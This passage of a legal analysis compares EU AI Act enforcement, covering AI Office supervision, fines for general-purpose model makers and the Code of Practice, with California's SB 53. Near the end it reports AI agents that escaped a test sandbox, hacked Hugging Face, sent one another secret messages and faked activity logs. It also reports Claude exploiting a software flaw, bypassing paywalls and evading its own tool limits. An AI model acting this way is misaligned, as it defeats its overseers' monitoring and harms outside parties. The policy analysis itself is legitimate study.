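The second remedy bypasses national law. Article 75(1), as amended, makes the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems.

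The first group consists of systems built on a general-purpose AI model where the same company, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system. An example is a chatbot sold by the company that trained the underlying model. The second group consists of systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission has designated these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, generally because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

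Four exceptions take systems out of the first group:

- systems related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and, within the limits of Article 74(6), financial institutions
- systems used in the administration of justice

National authorities supervise these instead, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The European Parliament and Council say the exceptions exist mainly because such fields already have specialised supervision. They explain the AI Office's exclusive role by its link with models. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and it would be awkward for 27 other authorities to examine the products that a model's maker builds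 on it.

The AI Office's power covers the providers of these systems, and deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. A supermarket that uses a model maker's hiring tool therefore answers to its national authority, while the model maker answers to the AI Office.

Incident reports follow the same division. Under Article 75(1a), a provider supervised by the AI Office sends its report there, within the usual time limits. The AI Office must then pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Paragraph 1a does not mention the country where the incident happened. If an American company's representative is in Dublin and its product harms people in Lisbon, the paragraph requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority, but not the Portuguese one.

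### How Article 75c works

If the AI Office suspects a breach, it can ask the company for information under Article 75a, either by simple request or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. A request by formal decision is binding. The AI Office can also enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order the company to preserve data or give it access to the AI system.

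If it finds a breach, it must first send the company its preliminary findings. It can then establish the breach, order the company to comply by a deadline and impose a fine, all in a single decision. The company can therefore be fined for a first breach, whereas under an order-backed duty it could be fined only after disobeying an order.

Article 75c(4)(a) sets a second-tier fine, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, for breaching "any applicable provision of this Regulation, including those not listed in Article 99(4)". This closes the gap in Article 99(4) for the companies concerned. They can be fined directly for breaching their incident reporting and post-market monitoring duties, and also the impact assessment duty if they are deployers bound by Article 27. The lower caps for small firms still apply.

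The clause covers only "applicable" obligations, so the AI Office cannot fine anyone for a missed high-risk incident report before the high-risk rules start to apply. AI literacy, however, is an unlisted duty that is already in force. Article 75c is worded so broadly that a model maker that does nothing to support its staff's understanding of the AI systems they run could now owe up to 3% of its turnover, while an independent software firm in Germany that does the same owes nothing. The AI Office is unlikely to pursue such a case.

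Under Article 75c(5), the AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments for seven kinds of disobedience, including refusing an inspection, not answering a binding request for information, and ignoring a decision that orders the company to comply. The daily maximum is 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The wording is clumsy because it uses "worldwide annual turnover" without repeating "daily", but a daily payment of 5% of annual turnover would make no sense.

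A company with a turnover of €10 billion has an average daily turnover of about €27.4 million, so its maximum payment is about €1.37 million a day. After 219 days the payments would exceed €300 million, the largest second-tier fine the company could receive. The number of days is the same for any company large enough for the 3% limit to apply.

If the AI Office finds a breach, it can also bill the company for the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff and technical equipment. Fines and daily payments go into the EU budget. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them, so a company that appeals risks a larger penalty. The AI Office has five years to act, and for a continuing breach the five years start when the breach ends.

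### Promises that become binding

A company under investigation can try to end the case by offering commitments. Under Article 75b, the AI Office may make them binding and declare that it has no further reason to act. If it considers them too weak to ensure compliance, it must reject them and give its reasons.

A model maker that had failed to report several incidents might promise to set up a reporting team outside its legal department and to send every report within five days. The promise becomes legally binding once the AI Office accepts it. A report sent on the tenth day would then break the commitment, even though it met the Act's ordinary 15-day limit. Article 75c(4)(c) allows a second-tier fine for that, and the AI Office can add daily payments until the company complies.

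Commitments let the authority change a company's conduct quickly, without having to prove every past breach, and they can be much more specific than the Act. In return, the company can escape a fine for what it has already done. If companies come to expect this, they have less reason to report the first incident, because the likely consequence of being caught is having to promise to report the next one. How much less will depend largely on how readily the AI Office accepts such offers. Outsiders will be able to judge this, since Article 75d requires the Office to publish its decisions on commitments and fines and name the companies.

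The AI Office may also reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments, if the facts change materially, or if the company obtained the decision with incomplete or misleading information.

### Two recruitment products, one model

Suppose that in January 2028 two companies, each with a turnover of €1 billion, launch tools that rank job applicants. Both tools run on the same language model. The first company developed the model, and the second is an independent firm that licenses it. In the spring, both companies discover that the model marks down applicants whose CVs mention a disability, and that employers in Germany have used each tool to reject hundreds of qualified people. Neither company reports this within 15 days.

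| | Model's maker | Independent firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who should have received the report | AI Office | Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator |
| Maximum fine for the missed report itself | €30 million, under Article 75c(4)(a) | None |
| What the authority has to prove | A serious incident took place and the company did not report it in time | A breach of another duty, such as the duty to warn about a risky system in Article 20 |
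| Maximum fine if it proves that other breach | €30 million | €30 million |
| Daily payment for disobeying a later order | Up to about €137,000, under Article 75c(5) | None under the Act, though national law may allow coercive payments |

When the facts are this serious, the Bundesnetzagentur could probably still fine the independent firm under Article 20. The difference matters more if the tool complied with the Act and employers misused it. The AI Office can still fine the model's maker for failing to report, but the independent firm may not be liable under Article 20, and German law has no other fine for the missed report.

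If the rejected applicants had been in Spain, and Spain had passed its bill as drafted, the independent firm would face a fine in the highest class for the missed report alone. The model's maker would face the same maximum fine as before, because the AI Office applies that maximum wherever the harm occurs.

Small changes to a business can move a company from one regime to the other. If a professional networking site designated as a very large online platform built the independent firm's tool into its service, the AI Office would supervise that system and could fine the firm directly for the next missed report. The same would probably happen if the model's maker bought the firm. Employers using either tool would still be under their national authority and would still have to report serious incidents.

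### What stays uneven

The distinction between model makers and independent firms is partly justified. A fault in a model can appear in thousands of products, and the model's developer is usually best placed to find and fix it. A single authority that supervises both the model and the developer's own products can also connect incidents that national authorities would see one at a time. But rejected applicants suffer the same harm whether the tool comes from a model maker or an independent firm, and an independent firm with a popular product may affect far more of them. The weaker fine for independent firms seems to result from how the Act divides supervision, since nothing in the Omnibus's recitals suggests that these firms' incidents matter less.

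The exceptions in Article 75(1) are harder to defend. A serious disruption of critical infrastructure carries the Act's shortest reporting deadline, yet Article 75(1) leaves AI systems used as safety components in that infrastructure to national authorities, unless they belong to a designated platform or search engine. If a model maker sells a hiring tool and a safety system for a power grid, the AI Office can fine it for failing to report discrimination by the hiring tool. But if the safety system fails and blacks out a German city, neither the AI Act nor Germany's implementing act sets a fine for failing to report it. Energy or cybersecurity laws may separately require a report.

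Exclusive supervision also has a drawback when the AI Office is slow or has other priorities. A model maker faces a broader penalty clause than its independent competitor, but only the AI Office can apply it. A national authority with good reason to suspect a model maker can only ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act, and may decline if it gives reasons. If it declines, the national authority still cannot impose the fine itself. The European Parliament and Council call for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" at the AI Office, but make this subject to the EU's budget procedure.

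## EU fines for makers of general-purpose AI models

The AI Office also supervises the models that AI systems run on. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. According to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the AI Act was at first meant to cover only applications of AI, and lawmakers added rules on models after ChatGPT launched in 2022.

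The EU AI Act has a separate penalty clause, Article 101, for makers of general-purpose AI models. It applies to whichever provisions of the Act are "relevant" to them, whereas Article 99(4) lists the duties it covers. The Commission can therefore fine a developer directly for failing to test its most powerful models or to report a serious incident.

### What model makers have to do

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to:

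- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training

Open-source developers don't owe the documentation for authorities or for other companies, unless their model presents a systemic risk.

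Article 55 adds the main safety duties, which bind only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, so the EU's rules reach more developers. Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act gives four duties:

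- **Evaluation, 55(1)(a).** The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", another name for red-teaming.
- **Risk assessment, 55(1)(b).** It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use.
- **Incident reporting, 55(1)(c).** It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
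- **Cybersecurity, 55(1)(d).** It must adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systemic risks that include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### Article 101, clause by clause

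The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official text (European Commission, *Article 101*) has no lower maximum for small firms, so a start-up can also be fined up to €15 million, though any fine must be proportionate.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider only if it acted "intentionally or negligently", whereas under Article 99 intent is one of the factors that affect the size of a fine. Fault is probably easy to establish. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about data protection fines, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it didn't know it was breaking the law. A large developer that released a powerful model without any adversarial testing could hardly claim to have been unaware, but one whose careful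 tests missed a danger would have a real defence.

Paragraph 1 gives four grounds for a fine. Point (a) is that the provider "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation". The Act doesn't define "relevant", but in a clause about model providers the word must at least cover Articles 53 and 55, which set their main duties. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for breaching its duties on evaluation, risk assessment, incident reporting or cybersecurity without issuing an order first. It also doesn't have to present a missed incident report as a failure of quality management or of some other duty.

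This partly closes the gap for a model maker whose power-grid safety system fails and blacks out a German city. If the underlying model presents a systemic risk, Article 55(1)(c) may also require the company to report the failure as the model's provider, and the Commission can fine it for not doing so. A firm that built the same safety system on another company's model would not have to make this report.

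Points (b) to (d) concern obstruction, and they apply however safe the model is:

- **Point (b)** covers a provider that does not comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
- **Point (c)** covers a provider that does not carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The Commission can ask it to correct a breach, reduce a risk or, in serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
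- **Point (d)** covers a provider that does not give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

Under point (b), a model maker can be fined for not answering a request, whereas Article 99(5) allows fines only for bad answers. The Commission seems likely to give companies a second chance, though. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can issue a new request if a company doesn't answer, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

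Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access in point (d) may include the source code, the servers that host the model and the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The Commission can ask for everything the company's own employees can see. It can also require the company to switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run. If the Commission uses outside experts, it must check their ties to the company and to other providers over at least the previous 12 months.

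The maximum fine for refusing evaluators access is 3%, the same as for breaching a safety duty. A developer therefore cannot reduce its maximum fine by keeping evaluators out to hide a breach, whereas withholding documents sometimes has that effect under the German act.

Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount of a penalty, but unlike Article 75c, which covers AI systems, it does not give the Commission power to impose one. A company that disobeys a request about a model therefore seems to risk only a single fine, which makes it cheaper to keep refusing once that fine has reached the ceiling.

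Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. In urgent cases, where a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before this procedure ends or even starts. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, and it can keep the model off the market, which would probably matter more to most developers than the fine.

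### When the duties and the fines began

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026, so in practice they were declaratory for the first year. DLA Piper's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) notes that most of the Act's penalty provisions took effect in August 2025, a year before the fines for model providers.

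The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives 2 August 2027 as the general compliance deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. These include GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, so until August 2027 their makers cannot be fined for lacking, say, a training summary for them. The leading models of December 2026 all came out too late to qualify, and the exemption matters less as old models go out of use. It is less clear how the rule applies if a developer keeps improving an old model under a new name. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to document why they think a given model does or does not qualify.

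A breach that began and ended between August 2025 and August 2026 very probably cannot lead to a fine, because EU law does not allow a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the company acted. Fines are possible if the breach continued past 2 August 2026. For example, a developer that released a model in October 2025 and still hasn't published a summary of its training data is in breach today.

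The Commission has five years to impose a fine, as it does for AI systems. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years.

### A voluntary code with legal effects

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or how many days count as "undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, fills in much of this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Bertuzzi reports that most leading Western developers signed the code, though Meta did not. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

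The Code sets these deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
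| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Signing the Code of Practice makes it easier to prove compliance. Article 55(2) lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to show that they meet their duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (an official technical specification). Only a standard will create a legal presumption that a company complies. DLA Piper notes that the Code does not, so the Commission can still find that a signatory that followed the Code broke the Act, though it would need a good reason because it has endorsed the Code.

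Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence, because Article 101 provides fines for breaches "of this Regulation" and the Code is not part of it. For example, a signatory that tells the AI Office about the theft of its most powerful model's weights 20 days after learning of it has missed the Code's five-day deadline. To fine the signatory, the Commission would have to show a breach of Article 55.

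The reporting duty may not cover the theft, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. If the thieves haven't used the model yet, the company can argue that the Act did not require a report. The Commission would then do better to argue that the company's security was inadequate under Article 55(1)(d). If the thieves had used the model to shut down a hospital, the late report would be strong evidence of undue delay, because the company had accepted a much shorter deadline as workable.

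The Code can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101(1) requires the Commission to take into account commitments that a provider made in a code of practice, but doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. Signing the Code and making an honest effort to follow it should count in a provider's favour. A provider that signed and then ignored the Code might get no credit, or the Commission might use the signature as evidence that the provider knew what it should have done.

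The Commission must also take into account commitments made under Article 93(3). A provider can offer these during talks about a risk, and the Commission can make them binding. If the provider breaks one, the Commission can reopen the case. Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a ground for a fine, although Article 75c does for AI systems. The Commission could still argue that breaking a commitment amounts to ignoring a measure under Article 93.

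A developer that did not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act, but must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest one way to do this, a gap analysis that compares the developer's own measures with those in the Code. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and model access. Meta can therefore choose its own testing method or timetable for incident reports, and is not bound by the five-day deadline as such, but it has to explain why its choices are adequate.

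### Is the wording too vague to support a fine?

A company could contest a fine by arguing that the rules are too vague, since Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a penalty to have a clear legal basis. The phrase "the relevant provisions of this Regulation" is very open, and Article 55 adds the terms "state of the art", "adequate" and "without undue delay". The science doesn't settle what these terms require either. Bertuzzi observes that officials have to supervise frontier models without much experience or scientific consensus on how to prevent harm at scale. If experts disagree about which tests are adequate, a developer can fairly argue that it couldn't have known which ones the law required.

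The best reply comes from competition law, where the EU has imposed fines of hundreds of millions of euros under equally broad wording. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped manufacturers run price-fixing cartels, even though the consultancy didn't sell the products and the Court had never ruled on such a case. The Court held that a rule can be clear enough even if a company needs legal advice to understand it, and that professionals must take special care in judging the risks of what they do. AI developers have lawyers who can give them this advice. The requirement of fault also protects a company that made a reasonable mistake about an unclear point of law.

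I find the reply convincing for "relevant provisions", since a model provider can easily work out which articles bind it. It is weaker for some of the duties in Article 55, because their clarity depends on what the company did:

| Duty | A breach that is clear in advance | A breach that a company could contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | No adversarial testing of a released model | Tests that missed a danger which other testers found later |
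| Risk assessment | No assessment of a recognised risk such as cyberattacks | An assessment that judged the risk too low |
| Incident reporting | No report of a death that the model helped cause | A report after 12 days about an incident with an uncertain cause |
| Cybersecurity | Model weights on an unprotected server | Good defences that a foreign intelligence service got through |

The Code leaves fewer cases open to dispute for companies that signed it, but it is harder to use as a benchmark for companies that did not. If the Commission fined Meta because Meta's tests fell short of the Code, the company could answer that the Commission was enforcing a voluntary text that Meta had refused to sign. The Commission would have to base its case on Article 55 and use its own experts to explain why the tests were inadequate.

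### What the AI Office has done so far

As of 6 December 2026, the AI Office has sent several rounds of questions, but the Commission has not announced formal proceedings or fines against any model maker. During the first year it relied on informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". According to Wilson Sonsini, the Commission still describes these as its preferred first tool.

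The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers keep people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a summary of their training data.

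In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission asked both companies for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents they disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

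Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because Article 2(8) exempts testing and development before release. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the case of Hugging Face, which has EU customers.

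Scannell's reading fits the text of Article 2(8) better, because the exemption has no exception for tests that go wrong. The article does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but a developer that runs a test in a sealed environment can say that it never chose such conditions. The Commission's stronger argument is in Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But if the model that escaped was not yet on the market, the Commission still has to explain why Article 55 applies despite an exemption from the whole Act.

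A further obstacle is that the hacks happened before the Commission could fine anyone. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reported on 31 July that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies. A fine would be easier to defend if it concerned what the companies did from August onwards, such as whether they reassessed the risks of the models they were selling in Europe or answered the Commission truthfully. The Commission later asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment and security since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Some of these questions would help with such a case.

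The companies supply those answers themselves, so the Commission needs some way to check them. In an open letter that Uuk describes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other supporters argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, but its staff and money are limited. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that he hoped the AI Office would not waste its energy on "niche concerns". His Irish colleague Michael McNamara warned that the US government might see enforcement as an attack on American business.

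Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

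## California: fines for breaking one's own safety framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, whereas the EU AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to test them. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A developer can therefore usually be fined for skipping a test only if its framework promised that test.

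### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, three main duties:

- **Transparency report, section 22757.12(c).** When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company.
- **Incident reporting, section 22757.13(c).** It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
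- **Honest statements, section 22757.12(e).** It must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.

Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must send the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework.

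The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above them, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight.

### The four breaches that cost money

The penalty clause, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies to a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

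1. It fails to publish or send a document that the law requires, or the document is not "compliant".
2. It makes a false or misleading statement that section 22757.12(e) prohibits.
3. It fails to report an incident as section 22757.13 requires.
4. It "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

The fine depends on the severity of the violation. A developer with revenue just above $500 million would owe at most 0.2% of that revenue for one violation, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to €15 million.

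The clause doesn't define what counts as one violation. A developer that skips a promised test and then reports it as complete has committed two violations, breaking its framework and making a false statement. The attorney general could argue that the report is a third violation because its false summary makes it noncompliant.

The table compares the main duties with the penalty clause.

| Duty | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer |
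| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework | Directly fineable | No such duty |
| Follow the framework | Directly fineable | No such duty |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Indirectly fineable, if the framework promises it | No such duty |
| Publish a transparency report | Directly fineable | Declaratory |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Directly fineable | No such duty |
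| Make no misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Directly fineable | Declaratory |
| Report critical safety incidents | Directly fineable | Declaratory |

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. The penalty clause doesn't cover this minor duty, even for large developers, although the attorney general might need the text to judge whether the redactions were justified.

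Section 22757.12(e)(2) provides a defence for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely announces that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, without looking at the test results, meets the first condition but probably not the second.

The defence doesn't cover the other three breaches. If a company misreads its own framework in good faith and leaves out a safeguard, it may avoid a penalty for saying it complied. It can still be penalised for the missing safeguard, though an honest mistake might reduce the amount.

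### Testing only as promised

SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics, but the developer chooses the approach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

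Fining large developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them some reason to write vague ones. Suppose two developers each spend two days testing whether a new model can help people make biological weapons before they release it. The first company's framework promises four weeks of testing by outside biologists, while the second company's promises "appropriate evaluations". The first company has plainly broken its framework and risks a penalty of up to $1 million. To penalize the second, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that two days of testing was not appropriate.

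The law sets a low minimum standard for frameworks. It defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document that provides for no assessment at all would probably not comply. But nothing in the definition requires the protocols to be good, so weak ones would still count.

A developer can also lower its own standard. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification, but the law sets no criteria for the justification. The 30-day limit for publishing appears to run from the date of the change. On a literal reading, a company could drop a test, release a model and publish the weaker framework four weeks later. During those weeks it would have to avoid suggesting that it still followed the old version, because that would be misleading.

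The duty to send summaries to the state has a similar limit. It applies to "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, so a developer that makes no such assessment has nothing to summarize, unless it promised one in its framework.

### Smaller developers: duties without a penalty

The penalty clause, section 22757.15, applies only to "a large frontier developer". A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must still publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it owes no penalty under that section if it fails to do so.

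The threshold is based on revenue, not investment, so a start-up could raise $5 billion, spend most of it on training a frontier model, and remain below the threshold because it has not yet sold anything. A subsidiary of a large group can't stay below the threshold this way, because its affiliates' revenue also counts.

The Legislature meant to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, though the bill's findings acknowledge that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". Concern about burden explains why smaller developers don't have to write a framework. It is a less convincing reason to exempt them from reporting incidents, since filing a report is a small burden and an incident that kills someone matters just as much to the authorities when the developer has little revenue.

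California's Unfair Competition Law may offer another way to penalize these companies. It lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. But a court could conclude that lawmakers left smaller developers out of the penalty clause on purpose.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers have to report only critical safety incidents, which section 22757.11(d) divides into four categories:

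- **Model weights:** someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. A catastrophic risk means one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack.
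- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three categories require actual harm. If an escaped model shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the developer would have to report it. If the model stole $900 million and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report the theft only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

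Some real cases show how narrow the definition is. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of action by its model Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.
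- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own web-fetching tool.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, and it described the real-world impact of the cases as minimal.

SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report any of them. Nobody took model weights, and Anthropic described no death, injury or catastrophe. The remaining category of reportable incident is deception of the developer, but the first three kinds of action were directed at other people's systems. The shortened links come closest, because they hide their destination and Claude used them to avoid a limit that Anthropic had set. Even so, it would be hard to argue that fetching a web page this way showed a materially greater risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage.

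The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 is a harder case. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off their usual safety filters. The models attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the test answers. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

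Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the three categories that require harm, since no source describes an injury or anything near $1 billion in damage. It is debatable for the deception category. Around 700 agents joined the attack, and a report that the research groups METR and Redwood Research published later in August found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring.

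The exemption for safety evaluations covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. This counts against KQED's view that the hack is exempt because it began in a safety evaluation. OpenAI's better argument is that the incident did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A court could reasonably decide this either way, because the damage was limited but hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered.

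### How the bill shrank in 2025

State senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, was stricter. It would have required outside audits and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, rising to 30% for repeat offences. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first offence would have been more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law focused only on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations.

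An early version of SB 53 defined a critical safety incident much more broadly. The table compares the enacted law with the version of 8 July 2025, as described in an earlier analysis with the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| Category | Version of 8 July 2025 | Enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Any unauthorized access, alteration or theft | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
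| Catastrophe | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deception | Any deception that subverts controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

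The July wording would very likely have covered the Hugging Face hack, either as deception or as a loss of control that damaged another company's property. It might also have covered two of Anthropic's cases. Getting data without paying the fee arguably damages someone's rights in money, and the shortened links would have qualified if they counted as deceptive.

Lawmakers also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the committee's September analysis, other late changes raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, removed independent audits due to start in 2030, and added the good-faith defence. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after the tech industry lobbied.

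The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still argued that a $1 million penalty was excessive for "a possible paperwork error". They said developers might not know all the facts within 15 days, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a breach before any penalty. They also wanted the law to apply based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a smaller firm with a powerful model.

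The last of these points is their strongest, because it identifies the same gap that leaves smaller developers without a penalty. The others are weaker. The penalty has to reflect the severity of the violation, so a missing contact address should not bring a $1 million fine. A first incident report needs only a date, a short description and a few other details, and the developer can amend it later. A 60-day correction period would have made these duties close to order-backed ones. It would also have made little sense for incident reports, which are useful mainly because they arrive early.

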